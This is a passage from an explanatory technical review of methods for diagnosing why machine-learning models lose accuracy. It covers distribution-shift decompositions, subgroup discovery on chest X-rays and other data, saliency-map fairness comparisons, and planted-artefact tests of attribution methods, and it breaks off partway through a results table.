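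This sign can mislead. In the researchers' own insurance case, the demographic columns also appeared under both headings, but nobody found a recording fault. The hospital case also had a plausible explanation unrelated to recording. The researchers note that patients of safety-net hospitals go to emergency departments for very different reasons. Someone had to read the extraction procedure to establish that the field was defective, and this did not rule out a real difference as well.

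Ordinary SHAP importance would have led to the same column in this case. The number of emergency visits had the highest score, 0.499, followed by haemoglobin at 0.233. But the visit count would presumably have ranked high even if both hospitals had extracted it the same way, because past visits predict future ones well.

After the researchers corrected the extraction, the first-stage test for covariate shift was no longer significant. They conclude that SHIFT can help bridge accuracy gaps, but they do not report the model's accuracy after the correction or whether the test for outcome shift changed. A smaller but real drop could also produce a non-significant result.

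The missing accuracy figure is important because the gap could have moved from one heading to the other without shrinking. To see how, consider a very crude model that predicts "no readmission" for everybody. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, so this model would be right for 87.6% of patients at the first and 81.5% at the second. Its accuracy would fall by 6.1 points, exactly as much as the real model's did. Correcting the count of emergency visits could not change a single one of its predictions, and the gap would remain at 6.1 points. The decomposition could still change:

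| | Due to covariate shift | Due to outcome shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| After the correction | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The split in this table is invented. When the counts are too high, the safety-net patients look like the academic hospital's riskiest patients, so the covariate term accounts for most of the extra readmissions. Correcting the counts makes the patients look more ordinary, and the same readmissions then count as outcome shift.

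The real model is surely less crude, and the two figures may match partly by coincidence. But models trained to predict an uncommon event often give a negative prediction for most patients, and the higher readmission rate could account for much of the lost accuracy. A diagnosis has to establish four things, and the evidence is strong for the first three: the model relied on the field, the extraction was inconsistent, and the inconsistency was between the two hospitals being compared. The fourth, whether correcting the inconsistency narrowed the gap, is still an open question.

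### Too few older patients in intensive care

Zhang and colleagues did measure performance after a repair, in a case where they already knew part of the cause of the drop. They trained a model to predict which patients would die, using eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. The training data came from four hospitals in the Midwest and the test data from four in the South. Earlier work had found only small performance drops in this setting, so the researchers removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern data to make the drop larger.

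They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The score rose by 0.0366 from the Midwest to the South. Their method, which divides a gap among the pieces of a causal graph, attributed 0.0108 of this increase (29.5%) to the age distribution.

The researchers then added older patients to the Midwestern data and retrained the model. Performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on Southern patients alone or on both regions together, because only 250 Southern records were available. When they ran the attribution again, age was no longer a significant factor.

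The repair therefore closed a larger share of the gap than was attributed to age. A Shapley share need not equal the gain from a repair, and with only 250 records, both figures must be quite uncertain.

This is the most complete example in these studies of following a flagged problem through to its repair, but the researchers had created the cause themselves. The remaining records were correct, but there were too few of one kind, so the remedy was to collect more. The other roughly 70% of the gap came from causes they had not introduced, including differences in vital signs among patients of the same age and background. Those differences might reflect sicker patients or different monitoring equipment, and the researchers left them for future work.

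### Tumour slides and online comments

A diagnosis is harder to take past its first stage when the data has no named columns, as with images. Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, where the task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains tumour. They trained a model for each hospital, tested it on the other four, and divided each drop in accuracy between covariate shift and outcome shift.

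Most of the drop was attributed to covariate shift, so the appearance of the images seems to be a bigger problem than differences in how pathologists label them. The researchers note that this fits earlier findings that models improve when adapted to unlabelled images from the new hospital. But covariate shift in images can have many sources, including tissue stains, scanners and the patients themselves, and the study did not verify any specific cause.

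Singh and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a classifier of toxic online comments, which was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women. The first stage of SHIFT found a covariate shift. The classifier's inputs were 768 numbers that a language model computed from each comment, so a flag on one of them would have been impossible to interpret. The researchers instead compared comments from the affected subgroup, partly by hand and partly with another language model. They found that comments mentioning women dealt more with politics, race and identity, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

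### Models in routine use

All of the work so far analyzes past data with known outcomes. People who run a live model often have to wait for outcomes. In the meantime, according to Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, engineers tend to test every feature for a change in its distribution, which gives them thousands of results but doesn't show them which changes affect accuracy.

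When new data has no labels, a model's error can't be measured, so some researchers have tried to explain its uncertainty instead. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) estimates how uncertain a model is about each new input, trains a second model to predict that uncertainty, and computes Shapley values for the second model. Features with high values raise the first model's uncertainty, which the paper calls only a "plausible cause" of any deterioration. A model can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low, for example when it treats a blank field as an ordinary value.

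Other teams track ordinary attributions over time. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an emergency-department model from before the COVID-19 pandemic that became less accurate when the pandemic began. SHAP values showed that the importance of features related to breathing had shifted. That makes medical sense, and as in the atrial fibrillation case, the likely cause is a real change in the patients. Another review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), lists feature attribution among the techniques for finding root causes but notes that a person has to interpret the scores.

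Recording faults are common enough in live systems to be worth checking for. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (August 2025) describes a team that deployed a model in a hospital's live record system. The team had carefully matched each feature in the old data to its counterpart in the live data, but the distributions still differed.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged clinical models for 18 to 24 months after deployment. In the model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. Across the four models, a lower slope was associated with more missing inputs (standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42), but only very weakly with changes in patient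 demographics (−0.03 to −0.06). Many of the missing values in the two acute-care models were recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not arrived when the models ran.

This pattern suggests that the flow of data was a bigger problem than a changing population. But the study reports only associations, and Kopanitsa did not fill in the missing values to see whether calibration recovered. Instead of feature attribution, the study used simple counts of missing and late data, which are available without waiting for outcomes.

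Direct checks found large faults in a research setting as well. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, an October 2026 study on predicting deaths in intensive care, lists several errors its researchers found in their own software. They had filled in missing values differently in training and in use, which changed AUC on eICU by 0.13. They had also matched two laboratory variables to the wrong source fields. None of these faults produced an error message. An analyst who decomposed the resulting gap without knowing about them could easily have attributed it to differences in the other hospitals' patients.

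### A repair that failed

In the largest of the recent studies, the researchers tested their suspicions about what had caused a performance drop and found them wrong. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to rank more than 5 million people by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They looked mainly at the top tenth of the ranking. The share of people in that group who went on to be hospitalised or die fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020, which meant about 18,000 additional false alarms.

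To find the cause, the researchers compared how much each input had shifted with how strongly the model weighted it. In a linear model, these two quantities determine how far a feature's average SHAP value moves, although the researchers did not compute SHAP values. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including outpatient visits, hospital stays and several laboratory results. These inputs were plausible causes because the pandemic had changed how people used health care.

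Kolla and colleagues then retrained the model on the 2016 data, first leaving out all the suspect inputs and then one type at a time. The decline did not shrink on any measure.

Their published figures suggest a reason. The share of veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the model continued to mark a tenth of all veterans as high risk. In 2016 that tenth contained 48.4% of those who were later hospitalised or died. If the model had remained exactly as good at finding them, the proportion of correct alarms would have been

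$$\frac{0.484 \times 2.97\%}{9.99\%} = 14.4\%$$

which is almost the figure that the researchers observed. A list of fixed length contains more false alarms when the event becomes rarer, and removing inputs cannot change that. It remains unclear why the event became rarer. Kolla and colleagues mention that people may have avoided hospitals during the pandemic, but also that better data or new diagnostic criteria can change a recorded rate.

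Deleting inputs is a less precise test than correcting them, since a shifted input may still be useful. But this result is valuable because, without it, a list of 19 shifted inputs with an obvious explanation would have looked like a convincing diagnosis.

### How far each study got

Shankar and Parameswaran divide the work on a failing model into detecting the problem, diagnosing it and reacting to it. The studies differ mostly in how far they went after the first flag:

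| Study | Flag | Verified cause | Repair | Measured effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating rooms, Lundberg and colleagues | Type of anaesthesia | Broken link in the record system | None reported | None |
| Insurance, Singh and colleagues | Demographic columns | None | Model update for the affected group | AUC rose from 69.2 to 74.8 |
| Readmission, Singh and colleagues | Number of emergency visits | Hospitals extracted the field differently | Corrected extraction | Covariate test no longer significant, accuracy not reported |
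| Intensive care, Zhang and colleagues | Age distribution | Known, because the researchers had removed older patients | More older patients, then retraining | Gap shrank by 36.6% |
| Tumour slides, Zhang and colleagues | Covariate shift | None | None | None |
| Four clinical models, Kopanitsa | Missing and late inputs | None | None | None |
| Veterans, Kolla and colleagues | 19 shifted inputs | None | Retraining without the suspect inputs | No improvement |

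The two studies that verified a recording fault the researchers had not planted, one in operating rooms and one in readmission data, do not report how much the fault reduced accuracy. The repairs with a measured benefit consisted of training on additional or more suitable data, which can help whatever the original cause was. Measuring the fault's effect on the readmission model would take little extra work, because the researchers already had the corrected field and the true outcomes. They would only need to run the model again and publish its accuracy at both hospitals.

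## Explaining why a model does worse for some groups of patients

Performance gaps also occur between groups of patients within a single dataset. An investigator needs only the details stored with each image (metadata) to compare men with women or younger patients with older ones. But the metadata may not include the cause of the gap.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Several earlier studies found that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women, even when the training data contain equal numbers of both. One of them ruled out breast shadows as the reason. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found an explanation for the gap in detecting pneumothorax, which is that classifiers rely on chest drains, which often indicate the diagnosis.

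They sorted X-rays into groups that the network represented in similar ways, then compared the best and worst groups. These groups differed in how many patients had drains. The network also gave pneumothorax a higher probability when there was a drain, in both sexes and in patients with and without the condition. In CheXpert, a Stanford collection, about half of the men and half of the women with a pneumothorax had drains. Among patients without one, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. A network that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax will therefore raise more false alarms among men.

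The researchers then ran a form of intervention test by making drains equally common in men and women. On CheXpert images with the natural distribution of drains, the AUC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). After the change, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap, although a small difference could remain, and only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. A shortcut that affects one sex more than the other could produce such a gap even if every recorded sex and diagnosis were correct.

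For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the suspicious objects were ECG cables. The researchers checked 100 images from each of the best and worst groups:

| | Worst group, images with cables | Best group, images with cables |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A network that used cables to predict the disease would produce this pattern. Olesen and colleagues do not report a test on data where cables are equally common in men and women, so the link between cables and the performance gap between the sexes is still a hypothesis.

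### How subgroup discovery works

Most methods of subgroup discovery for images resemble Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Embed the images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. Domino uses networks that learned from pictures paired with text, such as CLIP. Olesen and colleagues instead take the numbers from inside the classifier they are investigating.
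2. Combine each embedding with the classifier's prediction and the true label.
3. Cluster the results, usually with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clouds.
4. Measure the classifier's performance in each cluster, on images that played no part in forming the clusters.
5. Describe the clusters, either with phrases whose embeddings lie close to them or with metadata that are unusually common in them.

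The third step determines what kind of group comes out. In a simplified version without true labels, the mixture model assigns an image with embedding $z$ and prediction $\hat y$ to the group $j$ for which this product is largest:

$$P(j)\; P(z \mid j)\; P(\hat y \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of the prediction. Suppose two groups are equally common, the embedding fits group 1 three times as well as group 2, and the prediction fits group 2 twice as well as group 1. The image goes to group 1 by 3 to 2 when $\gamma = 1$, but to group 2 by 1,024 to 3 when $\gamma = 10$.

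Eyuboglu and colleagues tested whether Domino could find groups on which they knew a model did badly, using 1,235 settings. In some settings the group was rare in the training data, in some it lacked a cue that usually went with the label, and in others it had more label errors. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Even when it finds the right group, it does not show which of these three problems caused the model to do badly.

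### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden groups in CheXpertPlus, a set of 223,228 chest X-rays that extends CheXpert with unusually rich metadata. They trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They then used CLIP embeddings and the simplified version of Domino to form groups on a validation set, and assigned the 22,281 test images to those groups.

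They compared the 15 discovered groups with 17 groups based on metadata such as sex, age, race, other diseases and the direction of the X-ray beam. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detects.

| | Discovered groups | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
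| Share of patients with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |

To check the method, Bissoto and colleagues planted two artefacts, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. They added each one independently to 80% of the images with cardiomegaly and 20% of the others, and trained a new classifier. On test images where the artefacts were no longer correlated with the disease, subgroup discovery separated all four combinations of tag and lines without any information about either. Someone who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger performance gap due to the tag. The method can therefore recover groups that differ conspicuously, but most real differences are subtler.

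To describe the groups in the real data, the researchers looked for metadata that were more common or rarer inside a group than outside it. They kept only statistically significant differences above a minimum size, roughly the difference between 50% and 35%. The direction of the X-ray had some of the strongest associations. Frontal and side views nearly always fell into different groups, as did frontal images taken from behind the patient and those taken from the front. The second split makes medical sense, because an X-ray taken from the front magnifies the heart. The model detected 59% of enlarged hearts on images taken from behind and 46% on those taken from the front.

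Pacemakers stood out in group A10, which had the second-lowest accuracy, 0.76. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so the researchers also looked through the images in the group. They suggest that the model used pacemakers as a cue and that this lowered its performance.

They then retrained the network with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, using membership of A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of normal hearts that the model classifies as normal). The increase is weak evidence that pacemakers had caused a gap. Even if all 200 labelled images had shown pacemakers and half of those patients had had enlarged hearts, a balanced accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is about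 as large as the increase. The original model's balanced accuracy on the whole test set was also 70%, so by this measure it did no worse on patients with pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy on group A10 was above average, at about 76%.

Several groups have no good description. A1 and A13 both consist of side views and have similar metadata, yet their accuracies differ by 6 points. A4 and A14 both contain many patients with tubes and other support devices, but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Descriptions also depend on the embedding. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracies was similar, but four groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. The researchers say they found associations but did not establish what caused the gaps.

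Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, object that discovered groups may mean little to clinicians. Their method instead predicts a chosen list of properties, such as age, camera and image quality, from each image, and corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known metadata. This makes the groups easy to name, but the method can't find a cause that isn't on the list. Even a convincing name needs checking, because Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, found no significant association between how many images in a group matched a person's description and whether the model did badly on images that fit that description.

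### How much of the gap comes from the grouping

The discovered groups have a wider range of accuracy than the metadata groups partly because the model's own predictions helped to form them. The published figures for the whole test set show how much difference this can make. The model detected 47% of enlarged hearts and cleared 94% of normal ones, with an overall accuracy of 87%, which implies that about 15% of the images show an enlarged heart. Out of every 1,000 images, that gives approximately:

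| | Enlarged heart | Normal heart | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts enlarged | 70 | 51 | 58% |
| Model predicts normal | 80 | 799 | 91% |

Splitting the images by the model's answer, without any clustering, produces groups with accuracies of 58% and 91%. The 15 discovered groups have accuracies from 61% to 92%.

The worst of them, A5, is close to one half of this simple split. Its only distinctive feature is that the model gave positive predictions. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in A5 but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. About 61% of the patients in A5 have cardiomegaly, so the accuracy is 61%. This shows that the model's positive predictions are often wrong, which is useful, but it does not identify a kind of patient for whom the model works badly.

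Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in disease prevalence cannot explain all the disparities, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC also vary and do not depend on prevalence. But these measures do depend on which predictions a group contains. A group with only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% by definition.

AUC can fall for the same reason. Suppose a model gives only two scores, high and low, and that half of the sick patients and a tenth of the healthy ones get the high score. Its AUC is 0.70, counting ties as half. Among patients with the high score, everyone is tied, so the AUC is 0.50, although the model gives each patient the same score as before.

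Measuring performance on separate test images guards against groups that look bad by chance, but it does not remove this effect, because the model's prediction for a new image still helps determine which group the image joins. The problem is stronger in Domino's original version, which also uses the true labels. A prediction and a label together show whether the model was wrong, so the clustering can simply group the model's mistakes together. Olesen and colleagues separate patients with and without the disease before clustering, then pick out the groups with the largest errors. Their conclusion about drains is safer because the final test compared men and women without using the clusters.

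In an earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between the best and worst groups grew as $\gamma$ rose. Purity, which measures how far the images in a group share a known attribute, held steady at first and then fell sharply. They chose values of $\gamma$ just before that fall, 10 for the chest X-rays and 50 for a collection of skin lesion images.

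In the skin data, this produced a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The model must have called about 700 of the harmless lesions malignant, so the group is mostly false alarms. These might share a visible cause and are worth checking for one, but the 5% figure alone is not evidence that they do.

The most extreme approach is to group examples by whether the model was right. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) does this to train better models and explains why it can work. If a model follows a shortcut 98% of the time and the shortcut gives the correct answer for 95% of examples, the exceptions to the shortcut are 5% of all examples but about 72% of the model's mistakes. Collecting mistakes is a sensible way to find such exceptions, but accuracy differs by 100 percentage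 points between the examples the model got right and those it got wrong, whatever caused the mistakes.

Defining the groups by features of the patients is a safer way to measure a gap. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) does this for tabular data. It tries every split on every input column, keeps the one that most strongly separates high accuracy from low, and repeats this within each part. It still uses the labels to choose the splits, so the groups need checking on new data, but a patient's own prediction doesn't affect which group the patient joins.

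Their small demonstration also shows why an explanation of predictions can miss a data problem. It has 300 points with two features, $x$ and $y$. The classifier uses only $x$, and the researchers flipped some of the labels where $y$ was above 12. The program reported an accuracy of 72% for $y$ above 10.96 and 100% below it. An attribution of the classifier's predictions would attribute them entirely to $x$, even though all the errors are at high values of $y$.

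### Similar saliency maps for groups with different sensitivity

Another way to look for the cause of a gap is to check whether the model uses different parts of the image for different groups. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) did this with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The study used 90,595 eye photographs and compared the five largest ethnic groups in the data. Sensitivity was lowest for Caucasian patients, at 0.54, and highest for patients of Indian origin, at 0.77. The share of healthy eyes that the model classified as healthy varied much less, from 0.94 to 0.97.

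The researchers drew saliency maps with two methods, scaled each map so that its values added up to one, and averaged the maps within each group. They then compared the averages with a measure called the Explanation Consistency Score:

$$\text{ECS}(g_1, g_2) = 1 - \text{JS}(\mu_{g_1} \,\|\, \mu_{g_2})$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the average map of group $g$, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Each group's average score against the other four was 0.89 to 0.92 with one saliency method and 0.85 to 0.88 with the other. The maps remained similar when the researchers compared only patients with the same grade of disease, although less so for the mildest grade.

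Groups with better performance tended to have slightly less typical maps. The rank correlation between performance and consistency was −0.80 for one method and −0.60 for the other. This is weak evidence of a relationship, because with only five groups, a correlation at least as strong as −0.80, whether positive or negative, arises by chance about 13% of the time.

The high scores make it unlikely that the model relies mainly on the retina in one group and mainly on, say, a fixed corner of the photograph in another. They leave many other explanations open, including any that affect only the errors. Djoumessi and Berens included only correctly classified images, so the score leaves out the maps of patients whose disease the model missed. Those patients, 46% of the Caucasian cases and 23% of the Indian-origin cases, account for the gap in sensitivity.

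Averages can also hide differences between individual maps. Suppose half of the maps in one group have all their relevance on the left of the retina and half have it all on the right, while every map in another group has it split evenly between the two sides. The two averages would be identical, so the ECS would be 1. In the real data, individual maps resembled their own group's average only moderately, with scores of 0.53 to 0.57 for the first saliency method. These scores were similar in all five groups, which makes such an extreme difference less likely, but groups with similar scores could still contain different kinds of map.

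An artefact in a minority of images could also go unnoticed. Suppose two groups have identical average maps, and an artefact is then added to 20% of the images in one group. If the artefact receives all the relevance in those images and lies where there was none before, the ECS falls to 0.89, still in the range the researchers describe as high. They give no score for a model known to rely on different evidence in different groups, so it is hard to say how low a worrying score would be.

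The maps were also coarse. They divided each 512 by 512 pixel photograph into a 16 by 16 grid, and the first signs of retinopathy are small. The relevance could fall in the same cells for two groups even if the model responded to a lesion in one group and a speck of dust in the other. Faults in the diagnoses, such as less reliable labels for one group, may not change where the relevance falls.

### When even the best possible model performs unequally

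A performance gap between groups may not be caused by a defect. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, which gives the true probability of disease for every combination of inputs, will not generally perform equally well for groups whose data differ.

Suppose patients are either clear cases, of whom 5% have the disease, or unclear cases, of whom 40% do, and the inputs contain nothing that would separate them further. The most accurate model predicts "no disease" for everybody, so it is wrong on 5% of clear cases and 40% of unclear ones. Its error is then 12% in a group with 20% unclear cases and 22.5% in a group with 50%. No model with the same inputs can have a lower error in either group.

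Such a gap disappears when one compares like with like. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until it matches group $a$ on some chosen variable, then compute

$$T_a = E[m \mid A = a] - M_a$$

where $m$ is the performance measure, $A$ is the patient's group and $M_a$ is the performance in the reweighted population. In the example, a population reweighted to contain 50% unclear cases has an error of 22.5%, the same as the second group, so $T_a$ is zero. The right variable to match on depends on how the groups differ:

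| How the groups differ | What to match on, for a model that is not told the group |
|---|---|
| Different mix of inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk | The inputs |
| The disease is more common in one group, but looks the same in both | The true diagnosis |
| The same inputs carry different risks in other ways, for example because the disease looks different in one group | Neither the inputs nor the diagnosis is enough |

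In the second row, sensitivity and specificity should be equal across groups, but other measures may differ. For example, positive predictions will be right more often in the group where the disease is more common. For the best possible model that is given each patient's group, matching patients on predicted risk removes the gap in all three rows.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Matching on the inputs explained much of the difference in performance for predicting income, but generally not for predicting public health insurance. For insurance, adding each person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, so the relationship between the other inputs and insurance seems to differ between groups. Missing variables could be the reason, as when an employment model failed in Maryland because education was left out of the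 census data.

A model can make avoidable errors even when $T_a$ is zero. Suppose it predicts "disease" for every unclear case, which raises its error on them from 40% to 60%. The second group's error rises to 32.5%, of which 10 points are avoidable. The reweighted population also has an error of 32.5%, so $T_a$ is still zero. These checks can also miss biased labels, because a model that reproduces the bias looks accurate on the recorded labels.

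Matching on the inputs also becomes meaningless when a patient's group can be determined from the inputs. Patients in one group then have no counterparts in the others, so the reweighted population consists only of the group itself and the difference is automatically zero. This is a risk with medical images. Djoumessi and Berens cite studies in which networks predicted demographic attributes from retinal photographs.

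Differences in disease severity could account for part of the gap in sensitivity on the retinopathy data. Mild disease, which is harder to see, makes up 31% of the cases among patients of Indian origin and 46% among Caucasian patients. If the model detected 40% of mild cases and 80% of the rest in every group, its sensitivity would be 68% for patients of Indian origin and 62% for Caucasian patients. Those detection rates are invented, but they suggest that severity might explain about 6 of the 23 points. Publishing sensitivity by grade and ethnic group would show how much severity explains, without the need for saliency maps.

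The chest X-ray groups should be compared with other patients at the same predicted risk. If cardiomegaly is as common in A5 as among other patients with equally high scores, A5 has low accuracy only because the clustering put patients with those scores together. If it is less common, the model overestimates the risk for patients in A5, and it would be worth finding out what they share.

### Where two groups or two models differ most

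Ordinary subgroup discovery looks for places where performance is poor, which need not be where a gap between two groups is widest. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search for the gap directly. Their program, DiffSub, takes a table of data on two populations and looks for a rule, such as a range of ages combined with a range of cholesterol levels, inside which the two have very different outcomes. It chooses the rule $s$ that maximises

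$$G(s)\,E(s) - \lambda\, C(s)$$

$E$ measures how much the outcomes of the two populations differ inside the subgroup. $G$ is larger when the subgroup covers a good share of both populations, which stops the program from picking a few odd cases. $C$ measures how much the outcome still depends on the other features inside the subgroup, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this. Without the penalty, the program might report a difference between men and women that arises only because the men in the subgroup are older.

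In records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, a standard search found a group of people under 74 without certain heart and brain diseases. Their mortality was low but hardly differed between men and women. DiffSub found a group of patients with diabetes whose overall mortality was not unusual, but in which many more men than women died.

DiffSub can also compare two classifiers. Xu and Vreeken trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to predict who has a high income in a census dataset. They then used DiffSub to search for groups of people on whom the two models' error rates differed. It picked out people without a doctorate who had capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725 dollars. The logistic regression was wrong for 20% of these people and gradient boosting for 3%.

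Both models are tested on the same people and labels, so differences in the population or in how outcomes were recorded can't explain this gap. About two-thirds of the subgroup have high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole dataset, and Xu and Vreeken conclude that the linear model performs poorly where incomes differ so strongly from the overall pattern. The second model's 3% error shows that the capital gains column and its labels are good enough to predict from, and nothing suggests that anyone recorded capital gains wrongly. An investigator who saw only the logistic regression's errors might have started by checking that column for faults.

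DiffSub works only on tabular data and finds one subgroup at a time. Its results can mislead if an important variable is missing. Xu and Vreeken advise treating each subgroup as a hypothesis that needs outside confirmation.

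## Experiments with planted artefacts

Researchers plant defects in data to measure how often attribution misses them. Suppose they stamp a hospital tag on every X-ray of one class and train a model on the result. If an intervention test confirms that the model depends on the tag, a good saliency map should highlight the tag. They can also measure false alarms by training a second model on the untouched images, so that it has no reason to depend on the tag, and checking whether its maps highlight the tag on stamped images.

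### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues cut birds and dogs out of photographs, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network named the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. It also scored 97% on the collages, compared with 94% for a network of the same design on ordinary photographs, so the defect made the model look slightly better.

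The researchers then drew saliency maps with 15 attribution methods for 190 images, and compared each map with a mask that marked the right answer. They used the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two pictures in many small windows and averages the results. For a window $a$ of one picture and the matching window $b$ of the other, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

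where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Windows with unrelated patterns have a covariance near zero, so they score close to 0.

The stricter of the two masks was white over the whole background and black over the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. Even a good map does badly here because the mask is flat inside the background, so the covariance in the formula is zero there and any texture in the map lowers the score. A network that recognises bamboo by its stalks will produce a patchy map, which scores lower even if all the relevance is on the background. The two lowest-scoring methods use squared gradients or their variance, which tends to leave a few bright points on a dark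 map.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also used a relaxed mask, which they made by applying the same method to the background without the animal and setting the animal's area to zero. Against this mask, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. But the mask comes from the method under test, so it mainly checks whether the map of the background stays the same when an animal is added. A method that produced the same map for every image would also score well. The highest score, 0.98, came from one of the two methods that had scored below 0.08 on the strict mask.

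He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, repeated the test with planes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. Their network reached 97% accuracy on pictures with these pairings, 90% on the backgrounds alone and 58% on the objects alone. Compared with a mask of the background, the explanations from plain integrated gradients scored 0.25, while those from a variant that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image scored 0.81. He, Chen and colleagues conclude that the variant is better at revealing the shortcut.

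In pictures of cats on coasts and planes in bedrooms, the network followed the background 65% of the time and the object in the rest. It had therefore learned something about the objects, so integrated gradients, which highlighted both the sky and the plane, may have been partly right. A planted defect gives a known answer for testing an explanation method only if someone has checked how far the model depends on it. The network's score of 97% on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for a prediction, but not that the network ignores the object when there is one.

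### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

A background fills most of a picture, so even a random relevance map would put most of the relevance there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran harder tests in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays from five stages of growth, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they marked one class with a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH", like a hospital's initials, on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

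They also measured how strongly each model depended on the artefact. The spurious score for an artefact $c$ planted in class $j$ is

$$\text{SC} = P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class for a clean image and $x + c$ is the same image with the artefact added. If a model assigns 1,000 clean X-rays to other classes, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model defective if it scored above 0.85 on one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 on all three artefacts for every class. Models in between, which depend on an artefact only partly, fall outside both definitions, although real shortcuts may often be like that.

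Four comparisons, each using SSIM, then measure how reliable a method's maps are:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | The map highlights the tag |
| Cause for concern | The defective and normal models' maps of a clean image | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | The defective and normal models' maps of a tagged image | The normal model looks defective |
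| False alarm against the mask | The normal model's map of a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | The map highlights a tag that the model does not use |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of someone who does not know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the mask |
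|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
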